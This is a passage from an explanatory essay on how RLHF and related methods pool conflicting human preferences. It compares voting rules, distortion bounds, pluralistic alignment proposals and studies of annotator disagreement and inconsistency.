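Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. But a method might still come close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how close by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method delivers. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, they prove that every method has a distortion of at least

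(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case a method delivers only about 40% of the achievable utility. The proof resembles the 80/20 example. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a tiny utility from every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, every answer wins half its comparisons, so any method can only guess which answer is special.

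The bound depends on how much σ curves. At β = 5, a tiny preference shifts the probability of a choice at a rate of 1.25 per unit of utility, but a full unit shifts it by only 0.49, so the bound is about 2.5 (1.25 / 0.49). As β approaches 0, choices become noisier, the curve straightens, and the bound falls to 1. Noisy choosers therefore reveal more about average strength of preference than consistent ones do, provided there are enough of them.

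One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the bound. It replaces scores with a game between two versions of the AI system. Both answer the same request, and a randomly drawn annotator picks the winner by choosing the answer they prefer. Training looks for a version that wins at least half the time against any opponent. With a fixed list of answers and no other constraint, this is equivalent to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks an answer at random, using probabilities that no other lottery can beat on average. If one answer wins a majority against each of the others, it gets probability 1. In the earlier majority cycle among X, Y and Z, each option gets one third.

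RLHF does worse. Gölz and colleagues show that with no limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point, RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to β, twice as fast as the bound. In this case, the distortion never exceeds the bound's square, which is about 6.4 at β = 5. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the starting model. Under such a constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds.

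The exponential result relies on an unusual situation in which one answer dominates the comparisons although the starting model almost never gives it. The reward model learns about the other two answers mainly from their comparisons with the dominant one, and so ranks them wrongly against each other. But those two are the only answers that the constrained system can realistically give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, shows that this mismatch between the answers compared and the answers the starting model gives causes the exponential growth. If the comparisons come from the starting model's own distribution of answers, a version of RLHF with clipped rewards is within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. If they don't, the paper finds that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This removes most of the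 case for thinking RLHF is exponentially bad, but does not change the lower bound for all methods.

Despite its guarantee, Nash learning picks the majority's choice when there are only two answers, so it would drop the Pell Grant information just as RLHF does. All these bounds also assume that everyone has the same β and that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a shared scale. If some people have twice as much at stake as the scale allows, we can halve everyone's utilities to fit, but then β doubles and the guarantee becomes about half as good. Gölz and colleagues measure how much is lost after utilities have been compared between people, but their theorems don't help us make that comparison.

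### What the remedies assume

Shirali and colleagues propose recording some information about who made each choice. A win rate of one half may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps disagree strongly. Linking two labels by the same person helps distinguish these cases, because in a divided population each person's choices on similar questions tend to be consistent. They use such pairs to estimate how much preferences vary between people, then use the estimate to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model. Without this correction, DPO also follows the Borda count.

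If every type of annotator labels every pair, training can identify the answer with the higher total utility by using only the cases in which all the types agree. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) equals e^t, the odds that they agree on *y* instead of *y′* are *e* raised to β times the sum of their utility differences, and the sign of that sum shows which answer has the higher total. In the 80/20 example, take four annotators who prefer *y′* by 0.10 and one who prefers *y* by 0.92. With β at 5, the exponent is 4.6 − 4 × 0.5 = 2.6, so they agree on *y* about 13 times as often as on *y′*. The method correctly favors *y*, but all five agree only about 2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training objective of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements.

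An experiment tested the method on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with three simulated groups who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for systems trained directly. These gains are modest, and the data would be expensive to collect from real people because the experiment resampled the three groups' choices on each pair until they agreed.

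Knowing which annotator made each choice doesn't separate β from utility either. Shirali and colleagues average everyone's utilities equally and write that unequal weights would need strong justification. But the weights are equal only in the units set by assuming that everyone has the same β. Aouad and colleagues defend the same average by citing Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which doesn't determine the weights.

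Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator does not require annotators' identities. It changes only the fitting step, judging the scores by how many choices they predict correctly instead of by how probable they make those choices. It assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, two answers with equal average utility each win exactly half the time, and an answer with higher average utility wins more than half. The majority's choice is therefore always the better one on average. The assumption fails in the cases that make pooling worrying, such as the Pell Grant and 80/20 examples, where a minority has a lot at stake and the majority has little.

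The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and a utility function was fitted to each persona. Standard RLHF and the sign estimator were then applied to choices generated from these functions, and their estimates were compared with the true average. The angle between the estimated and true directions fell from about 63° with standard RLHF to 41° with the sign estimator, and disagreement with the average preference fell from 12 or 13% to about 8%. This improvement is encouraging because the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. But they differed by only 10 percentage points on average in how likely they were to prefer an answer, and all had the same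 level of noise by construction, so the experiment could not show what happens when consistency varies.

Asking each person for two comparisons can reveal more. Halpern and colleagues report results by two groups of researchers who assume that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each is. Developers could then pursue goals other than the highest average utility, such as the highest product of utilities. But the method must use the fact that the same person made both choices. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to the Borda count and Nash learning no matter how many comparisons each person makes. And if annotators choose without noise, their choices show how they trade one feature against another but not how much they care overall, because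 multiplying all of a person's weights by ten changes none of her choices.

The most direct attempt to measure intensity uses response times. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold *b*. The evidence drifts towards the preferred option at a speed *v*, equal to the difference in utility. The probability of choosing that option is σ(2bv), so the threshold acts as β, and only the product *bv* can be estimated from choices alone. Adding response times allows *b* and *v* to be estimated separately. If Ann has a threshold of 2 and a drift of 1, and Bob has a threshold of 1 and a drift of 2, they choose the preferred option with the same probability, but the model predicts that Ann takes four times as long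 on average.

Echenique and colleagues prove that anonymous choices and response times are enough to recover the average utility difference, even if each person chooses only once, as long as everyone has the same unknown threshold. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a common β, and that caution may vary between annotators in practice. They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match in direction, their estimate scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 or 0.994 for the usual method. But the target was an average of Bradley–Terry estimates for each participant, so the test assumed that the participants' units were comparable. Standard datasets for training chatbots do not record response times, and developers would have to separate the time annotators spend deciding from the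 time they spend reading.

Measuring each annotator's threshold would still not put their utilities in a common unit. The model sets the amount of noise in everyone's evidence to 1 and assumes that a given difference in utility produces the same drift in everyone. If Bob thinks faster or more clearly than Ann, his evidence drifts faster relative to its noise, and the model will estimate larger utility differences for him, as if he cared more.

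## Proposals to choose the pooling rule openly, or to avoid pooling

Developers who use RLHF end up with something close to a Borda count because of the formula that links scores to choices, without having compared voting rules. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the rule deliberately, with help from social choice theory. The paper grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, and its twelve authors include voting theorists and AI researchers.

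Conitzer and colleagues want developers to decide openly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Developers have often recruited annotators through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk, although the finished system affects many people who don't work there. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, whose members are meant to resemble the whole population. Annotators could also rank or rate several answers instead of picking one of two, or comment in their own words and have a language model turn the comments into ratings.

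The rule for combining feedback can decide the outcome by itself. In their example, 23 voters rank options A, B and C:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff drops C, which has the fewest first places. Four of C's six supporters then move to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It discards the narrowest, A's win over B, so B wins.

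C wins the Borda count because thirteen voters put it second. All three rules ignore how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Social choice theory shows how the rules differ, but the developers have to decide which differences matter.

### Merging rankings or merging ratings

Conitzer and colleagues sketch two ways to put an explicit rule into RLHF, and call both reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. In the jury design, several annotators rank the possible answers to each request. A voting rule merges their rankings into one, and the developers train the reward model on the result. This costs more than asking one annotator per request. It avoids having to compare utilities between people, but that also means Arrow's theorem applies to it and a small minority can lose in almost every jury, however much it has at stake.

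The other design merges ratings. The developers train a model ψ to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. They then draw a large sample of characteristics that represents everyone the system will affect, predict a rating for each simulated person, and combine the predictions:

r(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

Here x is the request, y the answer, and fᵢ the characteristics of simulated person i. W is a welfare function, such as the average or the minimum. The sample of simulated people can match the population even if the annotators didn't, which is an advantage if the predictions are accurate for people who are rare among the annotators.

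The function ψ looks much like Harsanyi's extended utility function V, but V gives a person's utility, while ψ predicts what the person would write on a form. If Ann gives a 6 to answers that please her as much as Bob's 9s please him, ψ will predict lower ratings for her. Averaging the predictions then treats one point as worth the same to both of them. Conitzer and colleagues don't explain what would make the ratings comparable, so their design doesn't answer Robbins's question.

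Ratings also give annotators a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one annotator thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If she reports her honest rating, the mean is 5, but reporting 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median is 6 either way, and an annotator who only wants the median to be close to her honest rating can never gain by misreporting.

The median also requires less comparability than the mean. People's ratings must agree on which answers are better or worse, a level comparison, but not on the size of the gaps. The median resists exaggeration, but it also stays at 6 if the 0 is a sincere report of serious harm. In the Pell Grant example, a median would drop the information about the grant, as a majority vote would.

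### Duplicate answers and unanimous preferences

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and these can change which answer wins under the Borda count. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of B to the 23-voter example, and voters rank the two copies in random order. On average, B and its copy now score 35.5 points each and C scores 35, so C loses its lead although nobody's opinion has changed. Instant runoff still picks A.

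Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model has the same weakness, even when the copies are only approximate. To fix this, they weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-duplicates then share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. In their illustration, three answers are at corners of a square, and one has a weight of 0.375. After they add a near-copy beside it, the two have a combined weight of 0.42.

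They tried both methods on one request, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate descriptions moved the highest average score from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the scores under the weighted one. The test shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in real data. The weighted method also depends on a measure of distance between answers, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Two medical answers that differ by a single "not" may be close in wording but have very different consequences for the patient, so choosing the measure means deciding which differences matter.

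A reward model can also rank answers wrongly when all the annotators agree. Suppose its score is a multiple of an answer's length, and every annotator prefers a medium answer to both a short and a long one. The score can only rise or fall with length, so the medium answer can never beat both. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that models that score answers by a weighted sum of features can fail even when each annotator's own ranking has this form. Copying any one annotator would then respect every unanimous preference, but fitting the model to all the annotators' choices can still reverse one. The model uses the same weights for every comparison, and the features that dominate the data can skew those weights for a pair that differs in some other respect.

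Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to scores that are polynomials of limited degree. They also measured the problem in real rankings, where groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written for a deliberation. A weighted-sum model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which penalises the model for each such reversal, cut these to 0.44% and 1.72%. Both models were tested on the rankings used to fit them, so the figures don't show how either would treat new answers.

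The smaller percentage is more troubling because reversing a unanimous preference makes everyone worse off, which we can tell is a mistake without comparing utility between people. Reversing a majority preference, by contrast, may be right if the minority has more at stake.

### How well voting theory fits

In an election, the list of candidates is fixed and each voter can rank all of them. In RLHF, the number of possible answers is unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, conclude that results about voting need adjusting before they apply to RLHF. They see no clear equivalent of the rule that a majority's first choice must win, because RLHF isn't choosing a single winner, and they consider strategic voting a less pressing problem when there are so many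 alternatives. The need to score unseen answers is a particular problem for the jury design. A jury can merge rankings fairly, but the reward model still has to generalise from them, and the failures of unanimity arise in that step.

Their adjustments can bring back the comparison of utility between people that voting rules avoid. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by a majority, and many voting theorists think it should win. Dai and Fleisig restate this for RLHF by requiring a higher score for an answer whose average utility across the population is higher by some margin. This can favor a different answer than a majority vote would. In the earlier 80/20 example, *y* had the higher average utility although 80% of annotators preferred *y′*. The restated condition also requires a common unit of utility, which isn't needed to count votes.

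### Serving different people differently

Another response is to stop looking for one answer that suits everybody. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of pluralistic alignment in 2024. A system can show a range of reasonable answers, be steered to a chosen perspective, or give each kind of answer as often as a particular population would.

These systems would treat the student who has never heard of the Pell Grant differently. A system that shows a range would mention the grant to everyone. A steerable system would help her if she said that money was tight. A system that matches its customers would mention the grant only as often as they want to hear about it, so chance would determine which poor students found out. Showing a range seems best here, but only because one more sentence barely inconveniences the students who don't need it. With many topics to cover, someone would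 have to decide whose concerns deserve the space.

Forcing annotators to choose between answers may also exaggerate how much they disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three answers to 107 requests, with three people judging each request. For 79% of the requests, at least two answers had majority acceptance. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would produce the same result for about 80% of requests. The study shows that picking one winner discards answers people would accept, but the 79% figure is weak evidence that those answers reflect distinct cultural viewpoints.

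MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, still produces one system but is meant to protect minorities. It sorts annotators into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the AI system to raise the lowest expected score among the groups. This is the maximin rule applied to groups, so it needs level comparisons between them, which Bradley–Terry scores can't provide. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off, just as adding 10 to Bob's numbers changed the maximin winner. Developers could set each group's average score under the starting model to zero, but that would assume the starting model serves every group equally well.

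Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no groups, which four of them published in 2025. It fits a small collection of weighted reward functions to reproduce how annotators split on each pair of answers. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, functions with about 70% of the weight should score it higher. Three equally weighted functions can reproduce the majority cycle among X, Y and Z, which no single function can do.

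The functions may not correspond to real people, though. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair. Half of them may rank X over Y over Z and the other half the reverse, or half may rank Y over X over Z and the other half the reverse. The splits are identical in both cases, but everyone's middle option is Y in the first and X in the second. This matters little if the system samples from the collection to keep its answers varied, but developers who look for a compromise among the functions may find one that suits nobody.

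Sometimes people have to share an AI system. Conitzer and colleagues compare using separate systems to a dinner party splitting up between restaurants, but note that a national government may need one system for all its citizens. Separate systems with different goals may also conflict.

### Evidence on groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much the choice of raters and pooling rule matters. In their study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. The researchers trained seven language models on different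 selections of the ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a two-point one.

These are large effects for choices that developers may regard as technical details. But the annotators disagreed about what was toxic, so a bigger fall in toxicity doesn't show that a model served them better. Keeping every rating may also have helped by providing more training examples. The ratings also can't show whether men minded the answers less than women did or used the scale differently. Agreement about toxicity within the gender, political and ethnic groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so a model trained on one group's ratings still pools a good deal of disagreement.

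Nash learning has the best possible worst-case distortion for the population as a whole, but it can serve some groups badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026), Brodkey, Tamez and Roth prove that one system can achieve the same bound for every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap, using one comparison per person. The method keeps a separate lottery over answers for each group, gives a person who belongs to several groups a weighted blend of those groups' lotteries, and adjusts the lotteries and weights after each comparison. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the system is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning that the group loses almost no utility.

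They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Its highest distortion in any group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. But serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so most of the improvement came from not following the population's overall preference. In a second test, with a language model's simulated ratings of answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the new method scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random answers 1.74.

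Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee needs no exchange rate between groups because it takes the ratio of each group's result to the best that a single lottery could achieve for that same group. Doubling the utilities of everyone in a group leaves this ratio unchanged. Within each group, the guarantee still relies on the shared scale and common β of the original bound. Smaller groups would mean fewer people have to share a scale, but the number of preference comparisons needed grows as the smallest group shrinks.

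### Are preferences the right input?

All these proposals assume that annotators' answers express preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't, citing decades of research in which people answered survey questions despite having no opinion, or formed one on the spot. One of the paper's sources is PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of cases. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, someone rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and the harm of an equivalent request in different words at 0.

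Ghafouri and colleagues also found that consistent annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is more than random noise that averages out. They may be right, but the upper limit of the scale could explain part of the pattern, because a person who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent.

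They accept that many annotations are sound, especially when one answer is clearly better. A model can also reasonably learn from an unstable preference, since someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. Repeating a few questions would help separate such cases from answers that reflect no opinion. Discarding inconsistent annotators is riskier because it gives no weight to people like the erratic patient, who had more at stake than the consistent doctor.

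In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised the deeper objection that preferences don't capture the full content of people's values. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. On this view, a good medical assistant follows the standards of good medical advice rather than trying to give whichever answer patients would pick.

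This is a better account of what we want from a medical assistant, but people disagree about standards as well. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as the voters, each ranking the possible answers, and note that the principles might themselves come from an earlier vote among people. Combining judgements has its own paradoxes. In their example, everyone agrees that a system should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator thinks an answer is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both. A majority then thinks the answer is safe and a majority thinks it is helpful, but a majority also thinks the system should not give it.

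Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that they want agreement rather than a vote. When everyone accepts a standard, nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. But full agreement, like the Pareto criterion, will settle only some cases, and whoever settles the rest must decide how much each person's objection counts.
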